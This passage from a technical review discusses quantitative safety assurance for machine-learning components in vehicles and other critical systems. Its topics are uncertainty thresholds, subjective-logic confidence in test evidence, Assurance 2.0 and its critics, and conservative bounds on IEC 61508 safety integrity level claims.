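Some researchers use Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (2020) propagates uncertainty between ML components at design time, so engineers can compare how sensitive different architectures are to it. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) update a Bayesian network while the vehicle is operating.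 The network combines uncertainty from the model and the data with current environmental conditions, and they demonstrate it on object detection for automated parking. An assessor can see which dependencies a Bayesian network assumes, but those assumptions still need evidence.

### Dividing driving into situations

The adaptive patterns accept more uncertainty in less dangerous situations. Groß and colleagues give the example of driving at very low speed, when a rear-end collision would do less harm. They suggest that such situations could have separate safety goals with different integrity levels.

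In road vehicles, the integrity level depends on how severe an accident could be, how often the vehicle is in the situation, and whether the people involved could prevent the accident. A maker could abuse the second factor by dividing driving into too many situations. Suppose a maker splits motorway driving into ten situations of equal length and danger. Each accounts for a tenth of the driving, so the maker accepts an uncertainty of 10⁻⁵ in each instead of 10⁻⁶. Across all ten, the probability of a dangerous estimate is 10⁻⁵, ten times the original limit, although the roads and the vehicle are the same.

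Groß and colleagues cite clause 6.4.2.7 in part 3 of ISO 26262 against this. The clause, from the requirements on situation analysis and hazard identification in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), requires companies to ensure that the level of detail in their list of situations does not "lead to an inappropriate lowering of the ASIL". The word "inappropriate" leaves room for judgement, so an assessor should ask whether each situation is less dangerous for any reason other than its rarity.

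In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) doubt that such a list suits automated driving, because the number of relevant situations is virtually infinite and how often a vehicle meets each one depends on its own decisions. For example, a vehicle that avoids braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort will drive so that it very rarely needs more than 4 m/s². They would instead set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as severe injuries, and divide it among types of incident. A manufacturer would then gain nothing by splitting situations, because the contributions must still add up to less than the same limit.

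An adaptive threshold can accept more uncertainty than a fixed one. In the platooning simulation, if the fixed threshold is 10⁻⁶, accepting 10⁻⁵ for the half of the time when a driver is supervising raises the average accepted uncertainty to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. In return, the margin selector gains 0.27 metres. The trade is acceptable only if supervising drivers prevent most of the additional accidents, and they may not, since the operator in the Tempe crash was watching television.

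### Tests on a robot and in simulators

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, tested something close to a margin selector on a real four-legged robot. The robot crossed a room full of chairs, and a pretrained model drew a box around each chair to locate it. The researchers used conformal prediction to calculate that the boxes had to be enlarged by 0.73 metres for the robot to stay safe in at least 85% of new rooms. As the robot moved, it treated as occupied only the space that successive enlarged boxes all covered, so the margin soon shrank.

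Dixit and colleagues calibrated a robot's safety margin for the worst position in each room, and the robot stayed safe in 90% of 30 arrangements of chairs. Averaging the errors over the robot's positions instead gave a margin of only 0.02 metres, and the robot hit a chair in half of the arrangements. Calibrating for the worst position matters because the margin changes the robot's route, and the robot then sees the chairs from angles that the original calibration may not cover. A platoon of vehicles could have a similar problem, since a vehicle that moves closer to the one in front sees less of the road ahead.

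The experiment supports the pattern, but its target failure rate was far from those in the platooning simulation. The method was calibrated on about 400 rooms, each counting as one case, so it can't guarantee a failure rate below roughly one in 400. For a stricter target, the required margin becomes infinite and the robot can't move.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), Miao, Darir and Mitra simulated camera-based cruise control. Their software works out a set of situations that could have produced the camera's estimate, and the car acts as if the riskiest were true. Of 45 scenarios that were unsafe without this correction, 33 became safe, and the corrected journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 failures to wrong uncertainty estimates, in which the set did not contain the true situation and the car's caution therefore did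 not protect it.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that locates points on a runway, such as its corners, and gives an uncertainty for each. Because the network can give low uncertainty to wrong points on unfamiliar images, the software also checks whether the points are consistent with the runway's known shape. It calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from the points, works out where the runway should appear from there, and rejects the result if the points don't fit.

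The check detected faulty outputs on a set of runway images but was not tested in flight. It also can't detect every error. The four corners give eight coordinates, and six are needed to determine the aircraft's position and orientation, so only two are left for detecting a mistake. If the network shifts all four corners to where they would appear from another position, the points fit perfectly and the software accepts the wrong position.

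## Turning uncertainty into evidence in the safety case

A supervisor in a vehicle compares an uncertainty with a threshold, but an assessor needs a reason to believe that uncertainty, or any other figure in the safety case. For example, a sign recogniser might have a recall of 99.5% in a test, meaning that it found 199 of every 200 signs it should have found. The maker still has to show how this result supports a claim about performance on the road.

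### What a test result supports

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish a measured claim from a useful claim. The measured claim describes the test result, for example that a road-sign recogniser found 39,800 of the 40,000 signs in a test set. The useful claim describes what that result means for the system, perhaps that the recogniser will find at least 98% of signs on customers' roads. The safety case needs a separate justification for inferring the useful claim from the measured one.

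To judge how well a result E supports a useful claim C, they suggest measures such as this one:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

A useful test is one that an inadequate system would probably fail. Suppose an adequate recogniser would pass a test 95% of the time and an inadequate one 90% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06 and its logarithm is close to zero, so a pass is almost no evidence that the recogniser is adequate. If the inadequate recogniser would pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and a pass is much stronger evidence.

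A score on its own also doesn't show how much testing produced it. A recogniser that finds 199 of 200 signs has the same 99.5% recall as one that finds 39,800 of 40,000, but the lower 95% bound on true recall is about 97.7% for the smaller test and 99.4% for the larger. The score also doesn't show whether the labels were right or whether the test signs resembled those on the road. Recall doesn't measure whether the recogniser's confidence is calibrated, which matters if the car acts on that confidence as well as on the recogniser's answers.

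### Arguments about confidence

Makers can deal with these doubts with a written argument. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes an approach that Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011, in which the safety argument, which gives reasons to believe the system is safe, is accompanied by a separate confidence argument for believing those reasons. The two connect at assurance claim points, which mark claims in the safety argument that an assessor might doubt, such as that a description of the operating conditions is valid, that an item of evidence is sound, or that a conclusion follows from the claims beneath it.

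At each point, the maker gives grounds for the assertion, lists the remaining doubts (called assurance deficits) and explains why they are too small to cause concern. For the recogniser's test log, one deficit might be that the company checked only 1,000 of the 40,000 labels. This keeps the safety argument readable, but it gives no overall figure, and an assessor may struggle to weigh a few bad labels against an unrepresentative test route.

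Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, helps makers find such doubts. It divides the work on an ML component into six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. The maker builds part of the safety argument at each stage and links the parts under a claim about the component.

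For the recogniser, engineers would use the requirements stage to turn "the car keeps to a safe speed" into a measurable requirement, such as a recall of at least 98%. The data stage would cover labels and representativeness, and the verification stage would cover the 200 missed signs. If most of those misses were at night, the engineers might have to return to the data stage and collect more night images. Repeating stages in this way is an expected part of AMLAS. According to AMLAS, safety claims about a model are also meaningful only within the wider system. The University of York's *Research papers* page lists a version for reinforcement learning, AMLAS-RL, from July 2025.

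### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic puts numbers on these doubts. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use it to represent what an assessor thinks about a claim as an opinion with three parts. Belief b is the weight behind the claim, disbelief d is the weight against it, and uncertainty u is the weight that the evidence hasn't committed either way. They always sum to one. After r passes and s failures:

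b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty u is 1 before any tests and falls as results accumulate, whether they are good or bad. To get a single expected probability of success, the method normally assigns half of the uncertainty to success, giving b + u/2. Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, from which engineers can read a lower bound on that probability.

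The assessor may trust the test only partly. Herd and Burton handle this by discounting. They multiply the belief and disbelief from the test by t, the belief that the labels are reliable, and add the amount removed to the uncertainty. Unreliable labels therefore make the assessor rely less on the test, but don't count as evidence that the model is bad.

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) combines opinions about a model and its evidence to judge how confidently the model's maker can claim that it meets its safety requirements. Suppose the sign recogniser has a target recall of 98%, and its test gave 39,800 passes and 200 failures. A check finds 997 of 1,000 labels correct. The data supplier puts the data's representativeness at 99.5%. An opinion with a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01 can represent this estimate,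 since half of the uncertainty counts towards the expected value.

| Opinion about | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in the test | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% |
| Correctness of the labels | 0.9950 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 99.60% |
| Representativeness | 0.9900 | 0 | 0.0100 | 99.50% |
| Recall after both discounts | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% |

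The final belief is 0.99495 × 0.9950 × 0.9900 = 0.9801, and the expected recall is 0.9801 + 0.0150/2, or 98.76%. This is still above the target, but the lower 95% bound has dropped from about 99.4% to about 97%, so the maker can no longer claim with 95% confidence that the recogniser meets its requirement.

The assessor can now see that the recogniser fails because of the discount for representativeness, the only input that rests on the supplier's word instead of a count. With the label discount alone, expected recall is 99.25% and the lower bound is about 98.4%, which would pass. The assessor could ask which roads and weather the supplier compared, and try other values. At 98% representativeness, with belief 0.96 and uncertainty 0.04, expected recall itself falls below the target, to 97.3%.

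The size of the discount is also open to challenge. A test of only about 131 signs would produce the same uncertainty of 0.0150, so small doubts about the data have cancelled nearly all the benefit of testing 40,000. This follows from the discounting rule, not from sampling theory, and Herd and Burton call for empirical work on how well the rule captures the real statistical uncertainty.

Herd and Burton's example is a highway pilot that must hand control back to the driver at roadworks. The model recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. To allow for the small sample, they recommend assuming 95.6%, the lower end of the 95% interval. Discounting for poor calibration reduces this to 94%. The lower end is 91% if the test data covers 99% of the intended conditions, and 70% if it covers 90%.

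The calibration step is hard to defend. Temperature scaling can greatly improve a model's calibration without changing any of its answers, so the discounted recall would rise even though the model got the same 470 signs right. Calibration should affect a claim about the model's confidence scores, not one about a count of correct answers. The calibration opinion also contains an error, which changes the result only slightly: the formula gives an uncertainty of 2/482, or about 0.004, but the paper has 0.0002. An assessor can find both problems because the paper writes out the steps. Neither would be visible if it said only that the team had "reduced recall to 94% to be conservative".

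Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, apply subjective logic to the safety contract, in which certain assumptions guarantee a good enough output. They split the argument into a sufficiency claim, that the model works when the assumptions hold, and a resilience claim, that the system stays safe when they don't. In ordinary probabilities:

P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) × P(safe if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(safe if they fail)

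Suppose the camera works within its specified range 99% of the time and the system is safe 98% of the time when it does. If nothing protects the car the rest of the time, the system is safe 97.0% of the time overall. If a monitor detects 90% of camera problems and safely switches the function off, that figure rises to 97.9%. The maker can therefore count the monitor's contribution in the safety case, and the assessor can test whether it detects 90% of camera problems and switches the function off safely.

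### Defeaters and recorded objections

Discounting works only for doubts that someone has thought of and can quantify. Safety engineers use a broader tool, the defeater, which is a stated reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might fail. In the recall example, an assessor might object that the 1,000 checked labels all came from daytime images. The maker could then check night-time labels, or admit the gap and restrict the claim to daylight.

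The GSN standard has a dialectic extension for drawing such exchanges. A reviewer can add a claim or item of evidence that challenges another part of the diagram, and can mark that part as defeated if the challenge succeeds. Waymo's safety case format also records counter-arguments. With such a record, the next assessor can avoid raising a settled objection again and can reopen one whose answer no longer holds. For example, an answer based on the old model's night-time results may not apply after the model is updated.

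Counting eliminated defeaters doesn't show how likely a claim is to be true. Herd and Burton describe a method by John Goodenough and colleagues that gives an argument a confidence of 3/5 if three of its five defeaters have been eliminated. But one of the two remaining defeaters could be fatal to the argument, or both could be trivial. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, requires the maker to defeat every defeater or show that the doubt it leaves poses negligible risk.

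Some objections can be tested only once the system is in use. In 2023, Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy proposed that engineers write down the challenges that might arise during operation, link each one to the claim it would undermine, and monitor the system for evidence that supports the challenge.

### Updating confidence during operation

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of monitoring numerical. The method attaches safety performance indicators, a term from the autonomous-vehicle standard UL 4600, to individual claims. Each indicator compares a measurement from operation with a threshold, and a violation counts against the claim.

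The example is a traffic-cone detector. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%, and the researchers added some uncertainty because they didn't know how good the dataset was. During a simulated drive, the indicator counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames form one opinion. For instance, eight good frames and two violations give a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

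The software updates the opinion about the claim in two steps. It first adds the new evidence, which reduces uncertainty, and then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. Violations therefore count twice. The researchers intend this, because they want a violation to lower confidence at once and good results to restore it slowly. If the software simply added two bad frames to thousands of earlier results, the opinion would hardly change.

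In the simulations, a scenario with many violations lowered belief in the claim and raised disbelief, while one without violations strengthened the claim. Much of the uncertainty remained after a short drive at night because the software had too few observations. A fleet operator could use these changes to decide when to require human supervision or collect more training data.

Because of the double penalty, the result no longer follows from ordinary probability, so an assessor shouldn't read a belief of 0.9 after several updates as a 90% chance that the claim is true. It works better as an alarm level. The method also assumes that successive groups of ten frames are independent, which is unlikely when the car is approaching one row of cones. It also relies on the simulator's record of where every cone is. A real car usually has no such record, so it would need another sensor, a human check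 or some indirect sign of trouble to detect that it had missed a cone.

Another weakness of a single figure is that it averages over conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) addresses this by dividing a component's intended conditions into situations, such as "foggy, dawn or dusk", and keeping a separate opinion about the component's performance in each. It then combines these opinions with estimates of how often each situation occurs to form an overall opinion. If the car's estimated probability of rain is 80%, a missed detection counts as 0.8 of a failure in the rainy situation and 0.2 in the dry one.

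In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles, and stayed less certain for rare situations. The researchers then tried the method on an object detector and a large set of labelled driving images. These are the results for detecting people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
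| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The result in fog is much worse than the precise-looking figure for all images. Only about one in 1,100 people in the dataset appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so the average would barely have changed even if the detector had missed them all. When CUBICS combines the situations, expected recall is still 65.3%, but the uncertainty is about 21 times that of the simple total. The separate rows are more useful to an assessor than the combined figure because the maker can respond to them by collecting foggy images or forbidding use in fog.

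With so few cases, the starting assumption affects the result noticeably. The detector found 5 of 22 people in fog, or 22.7%, and CUBICS gives 25% because it starts by assuming success and failure are equally likely. Starting from a 10% or a 90% chance of success instead gives 21.7% or 28.3%. In clear daylight, the same change moves the result by 0.04 percentage points. The most extreme case is a foggy night with a single truck, which the detector missed. CUBICS gives an expected recall of 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67. Herd and colleagues rightly prefer this to reporting zero with confidence, but an assessor who read only the 33% would rate the detector higher than its one result justifies.

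Defining situations in more detail leaves even less data for each one. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, and most would have few examples or none. CUBICS also assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays constant, gives old results as much weight as new ones, and does not account for conditions that nobody included.

### The criticism of calculated confidence

A safety case contains many other figures besides these, and several researchers have proposed ways to combine them all into one number for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief-based methods related to subjective logic, and one used a weighted average.

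They tried to make each technique fail on a variation of its inventors' own example, keeping the original weights and rules where they could to avoid the objection that they had misused it. They succeeded with nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no worked example to reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one, so the fact that these three did not fail is little evidence that they work.

Six of the nine techniques could mask missing or contrary evidence. The counterexample is an argument that engineers have dealt with all 21 identified hazards of a system, with perfect evidence for 20 hazards and none for the last. An equally weighted average gives the top claim a confidence of 20/21, or 95%. No competent assessor would approve the system on that basis, because the hazard without evidence could kill somebody. One of the six techniques uses the same three quantities as the recall example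 (belief, disbelief and uncertainty), so keeping uncertainty separate doesn't prevent the problem.

The results of three techniques depended on how the engineers divided up the hazards. With the simple average, merging the 20 well-supported hazards into four broader ones lowers confidence from 95% to 80%, even though the system and the evidence stay the same.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the techniques worked in practice. In the only experiment, 31 master's students rated the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. Their repeated ratings of the same argument typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a category, and the technique's predictions were off by about as much. But its inventors had used the students' answers both to set up the technique and to test it. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments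 more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it did.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that the techniques for calculating confidence need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. Most of the papers offered a single worked example with a plausible answer, which can't provide that validation. Graydon and Holloway don't claim to have shown that confidence can never be calculated.

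### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers can mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, they note, engineers had serious doubts about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, while managers relied on risk estimates that left those doubts out. Words can also mislead, as when planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Bloomfield and Rushby consider numbers most useful when different parts of a system carry different risks, as they do under integrity levels, and a maker has to decide which parts need less evidence.

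They had previously calculated confidence by multiplying the confidence in all the supporting claims. With 20 claims at 99% each, this gives 82%, and large arguments always ended up with very low confidence. They no longer recommend it for general use. The new method chooses a formula according to why a claim has several others beneath it:

| How the supporting claims relate | Calculation |
|---|---|
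| Independent ways of showing the same thing | Multiply the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence |
| Separate parts of the problem, such as different hazards | Average the confidences, weighted by each part's share of the risk |
| One claim covers everything another covers | Take the higher confidence |
| Links in a chain, all of which must hold | Multiply the confidences, or add the doubts to be more cautious |

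In the main example, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run but that a fault might activate. Testing makes them 95% confident of this, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, makes them 90% confident. If the two methods are independent, the 5% and 10% doubts multiply to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

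The engineers must also be confident that the methods are independent and sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby record this condition as a sideclaim and multiply the 99.5% by the confidence in it. If that confidence is 90%, the overall result is 0.9 × 99.5%, or about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

But 89.5% is lower than the 95% the engineers had from testing alone, even though the second piece of evidence was favourable. The calculation counts the claim as having no support if the sideclaim fails, although the engineers could still rely on their tests. Including that support gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The published figure is cautious, but it could lead an assessor comparing two safety cases to prefer the one with less evidence.

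Assuming that claims are independent can give the wrong confidence even without the sideclaim. If engineers are 49% confident in each of two claims, multiplying the doubts leaves 26% doubt, or 74% confidence. But the true confidence could be anywhere from 49%, if both claims address the same concerns, to 98%, if they address entirely different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors who don't know how claims are related to try the alternatives and investigate further if the answer changes much.

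They state that their method is not susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. The formulas support this claim as far as the division of hazards is concerned. Splitting a hazard with 10% of the risk into two with 5% each leaves the weighted average unchanged, provided that the confidence in each half matches the original. However, the engineers have to use judgement to base the weights on risk, and equal weights would bring the problem back.

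The missing hazard is a harder case, because the weighted average by itself still gives 95% when 20 equally risky hazards have perfect evidence and one has none. Assurance 2.0 guards against this by requiring assessors to establish first that the argument is logically sound, with every supporting claim justified, and then to look for defeaters. An argument that does not address one hazard fails the first step, so assessors should not calculate a confidence for it.

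This handles missing evidence well, but poor evidence less well. Suppose the claim about the last hazard has enough support for a lenient assessor to accept it but deserves only 50% confidence, while the claims about the other 20 deserve 99%. The weighted average is 96.7%. An assessor who reads only that average would miss the weak claim, so the method needs a minimum confidence for each hazard as well as for the whole. Bloomfield and Rushby do recommend looking at how confidence is spread across the argument, which seems a better use of the numbers than the total.

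The reply doesn't meet the demand for validation. It rests on probability theory and worked examples, and Graydon and Holloway had already noted that sound theory doesn't guarantee accurate results when people supply the inputs. A test might give assessors safety cases with known flaws and compare how many they find with and without the calculation. Until somebody does that, a regulator has good reason to use these figures to find weak points in a safety case, but little to approve a system because the top figure is high. Bloomfield and Rushby would not ask regulators to rely on the figures more than this, since they keep logical soundness and the search for defeaters as the main tests and offer the numbers as an additional tool.

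## What integrity levels demand when the claim is in doubt

Even an assessor who distrusts calculated confidence has to work with one kind of number, because general industry defines its safety integrity levels (SILs) as ranges of failure probability. The ranges come from IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and computer-based systems on which many industries base their own rules. For a safety function that has to act only rarely, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, they apply to the average probability of failure on demand (pfd):

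| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures allowed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 demands |

A function that acts often or continuously has a limit on dangerous failures per hour instead. In both cases, the limits don't specify how sure anyone must be that a system belongs in its band. A maker may have good or poor reasons for believing that a system fails once in 300 demands, which would be SIL 2.

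### What a SIL means for software

Engineers can calculate a pfd for hardware from the failure rates of its parts. For software, the standard mainly prescribes development methods. *EN 61508-3:2010* (iTeh Standards, 2010) requires developers to apply techniques graded by the "systematic capability" they need, which rates from 1 to 4 how well an element's development guards against built-in faults. The techniques include coding standards, static analysis and formal proof. A team that has used the methods for SIL 3 can therefore claim SIL 3 without measuring a pfd, even though SIL 3 is defined as a range of pfds.

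Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, call the standard inconsistent about reliability figures for software. Its first part rejects them, but two later parts discuss statistical testing of software. The integrity-level bands also imply a figure for software, since a shutdown function fails whenever its software does.

They list several ways people arrive at a SIL. Some argue for it in words alone, and others infer it from compliance with a standard. Some use a model of how often the software fails, with a margin for doubtful assumptions. A team may also argue that a small, thoroughly analysed program contains no faults. Systems assessed in these ways could all be labelled "SIL 2", but they deserve very different amounts of confidence. Compliance is weak support because nobody has properly validated how well it predicts failure rates, and the standard ignores some obvious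 influences, such as the size of the program.

People also use SILs to express confidence, and seem to expect stronger proof for higher levels. The edition of the standard that Bloomfield and colleagues examined required 70% confidence in operating history and better than 70% in hardware failure data, and gave examples of 95% and 99% for operating experience. These figures concern the data that goes into a claim. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) found nothing in the standard about how confident anyone should be that a system belongs in its SIL.

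### Why the most likely value is too optimistic

Suppose an expert sees a 90% chance that a system's pfd is 0.003 and a 10% chance that it is 0.1. The most likely value lies in the SIL 2 band. To find the chance that the next demand fails, the expert has to average over both possibilities:

0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0127

This is in the SIL 1 band. A risk calculation for the whole plant should use the average, because it includes both the expert's doubt and the system's tendency to fail. The unlikely bad case contributes almost four times as much to the average as the likely good one.

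Bloomfield and colleagues worked this out for a smooth range of beliefs. They used a log-normal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and has a long tail towards high failure probabilities. It has two parameters, μ and σ, and σ controls the spread:

most likely value = e^(μ − σ²)

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

The mean is therefore e^(1.5σ²) times the most likely value. If the expert's most likely value stays at 0.003 and only the spread changes, the formulas give:

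| Spread σ | Mean pfd | Confidence in SIL 2 or better | Band of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.004 | 99% | SIL 2 |
| 0.87 | 0.0092 | 70% | SIL 2, barely |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 67% | Boundary of SIL 1 |
| 1.20 | 0.026 | 42% | SIL 1 |

Once confidence in SIL 2 falls below about 67%, the mean is in SIL 1. A maker who satisfied the standard's 70% figure would be just above that point. The expert with 67% confidence in SIL 2 can still be 99.9% sure that the system is SIL 1 or better, so claiming the lower level is much safer.

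The result doesn't depend much on the log-normal shape. Bloomfield and colleagues repeated some of the calculations with the gamma distribution, which is also lopsided, and got similar answers. A symmetrical distribution would behave differently, because widening it doesn't change the mean. But a pfd can't be negative, so an expert who is very unsure about a small pfd has much more room for error above it than below.

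Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 European experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. The experts gave their judgements four times, after a 20-minute presentation, after asking for more information, after seeing what everyone else had asked for, and after a discussion. Three remained doubtful and gave the system a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90% confident in SIL 2 or better, yet the resulting pfd was 0.01, on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1. An experiment with 12 people and one system can't establish how experts judge in general, and the researchers use it mainly to argue that the lopsided distribution is plausible.

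### Claiming a weaker level

When the evidence points to SIL 2 but assessors have doubts, their rule of thumb is to treat the system as SIL 1. The log-normal model supports this rule. If the most likely value is 0.0003, which is in the SIL 3 band, and the spread is the same one that gave 67% confidence before, an expert can be 99.9% confident in SIL 2.

Something similar happened when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software-based primary protection system had a target pfd of 0.0001, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. According to Bishop and colleagues, a review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 0.001 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could take over if the software failed, and the reviewers could make a stronger claim for the hardware. The regulators accepted the new figure.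 After licensing, extensive representative tests supported it with high confidence.

The outcome was reassuring, but nobody had stated how confident they were in either figure or how they had dealt with the remaining doubt. Bishop and colleagues describe roughly this reasoning: the experts were reasonably confident in 0.0001, so they claimed only 0.001 and then treated that as true.

Bloomfield and colleagues go further when a safety argument rests mainly on expert judgement and process compliance. They suggest reducing the claim by, for example, two SILs, and possibly capping the level it can reach. With a two-level reduction, a SIL 3 claim would become SIL 1, and a SIL 2 claim would have no SIL. This would be severe for ML components, whose makers often rely on evidence about how they collected data and trained the model.

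### The conservative bound

The Sizewell reasoning can be made exact. Suppose the expert will state only one belief, that with confidence 1 − x the pfd is below y. Many distributions fit that belief, and the worst of them gives an upper limit on the chance of failure. It places all the expert's confidence at y, the highest pfd the belief allows, and all the doubt at 1, a system that fails every time. The chance that a random demand fails is then at most:

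(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

To claim 0.001 on the strength of a belief about 0.0001, the expert needs:

x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x = 0.001

x ≈ 0.0009

The expert must therefore be 99.91% confident that the pfd is below 0.0001. Choosing a stronger belief hardly helps:

| What the expert believes about the pfd | Confidence needed to claim 0.001 |
|---|---|
| It is below 0.001 | 100% |
| It is below 0.0005 | 99.95% |
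| It is below 0.0001 | 99.91% |
| It is below 0.00001 | 99.901% |
| It is zero | 99.9% |

The doubt x can't be larger than the claimed pfd, whatever the expert believes about the system. A claim of 0.00001, at the strict end of SIL 4, would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues think it unlikely that real experts would express such confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

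The bound is harsh because it assumes that the system always fails if the expert is wrong. If the expert could be certain that any error was at most a factor of 100, the worst case would be a pfd of 0.01 instead of 1, and the same claim of 0.001 would need only about 91% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of assumption but consider it harder to defend.

This is harder still for an ML component. A sign recogniser that works well in Germany could misread most signs of an unfamiliar design, so its failure probability really could approach 1. The uncertainty wrapper assumes the same worst case for conditions outside its scope, so its formula for combined uncertainty, s + (1 − s) × q, is the conservative bound in different notation.

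### What failure-free operation adds

Bishop and colleagues agree that the bound is too conservative to be useful when it rests on an expert's prior belief alone. They therefore calculate how it changes when the system goes on to handle some demands without a failure. These are their results for an expert who starts out either 90% or 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005:

| Failure-free demands | Worst-case chance of failure, starting from 90% | Worst-case chance of failure, starting from 99% |
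|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

One success rules out a system that always fails. After 50 successes, the most damaging possibility left is a system that fails about once in 50 demands, because a much worse one would probably have failed already and a much better one would do less harm.

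Most of the support for a figure below 0.001 comes from the expert's initial 99% confidence, not from the ten demands. Testing alone takes 4,602 demands to show such a figure with 99% confidence. For conventional software, the expert's confidence can rest on decades of experience with the development methods. Makers of ML components have less experience to rely on, and they can't base the initial confidence on their test results and then count the same tests again. The demands must also represent real use, and somebody must notice every failure.

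The worst case in the table never falls below 0.0005, however many demands succeed, because the expert did not specify how the pfd might be distributed below that value. It can fall further if the expert assigns some probability to the system having no faults. Suppose the expert is initially 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005. The worst case after 1,000 demands is then 0.00019 if 50 percentage points of that confidence are for a fault-free system, and 0.00003 if 90 are.

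Bishop and colleagues think experts could reasonably hold such a belief about a very simple system with some formal proof of correctness. A conventional guard fits this description better than a trained model, which very probably still has faults. So the same 1,000 successful demands can justify a stronger claim for the guard than for the model it protects.

Testing can reduce doubt without changing the system, and so can a second, independent line of argument. British regulators expected risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and members of a British advisory group on nuclear safety proposed a companion principle, that makers should do such work until they were as confident as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted it by 2011, but the nuclear industry's safety principles did require independent confidence-building, including checks of the finished software by a team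 independent of its supplier.

### Doubt about test results and doubt about estimates

A maker who leaves the uncertainty inside the model relies on tests of the whole system. Suppose the system handles 4,602 demands without a failure, and the assessor began by treating every possible pfd as equally likely. If the number of tests is the only source of doubt, the expected pfd is about 0.0002, in the SIL 3 band. Now suppose the assessor sees a 5% chance that the tests didn't resemble real use, in which case the system would fail once in ten demands:

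0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0052

The result is in the SIL 2 band. Ten times as many tests of the same kind would lower it only to about 0.0050, because almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt.

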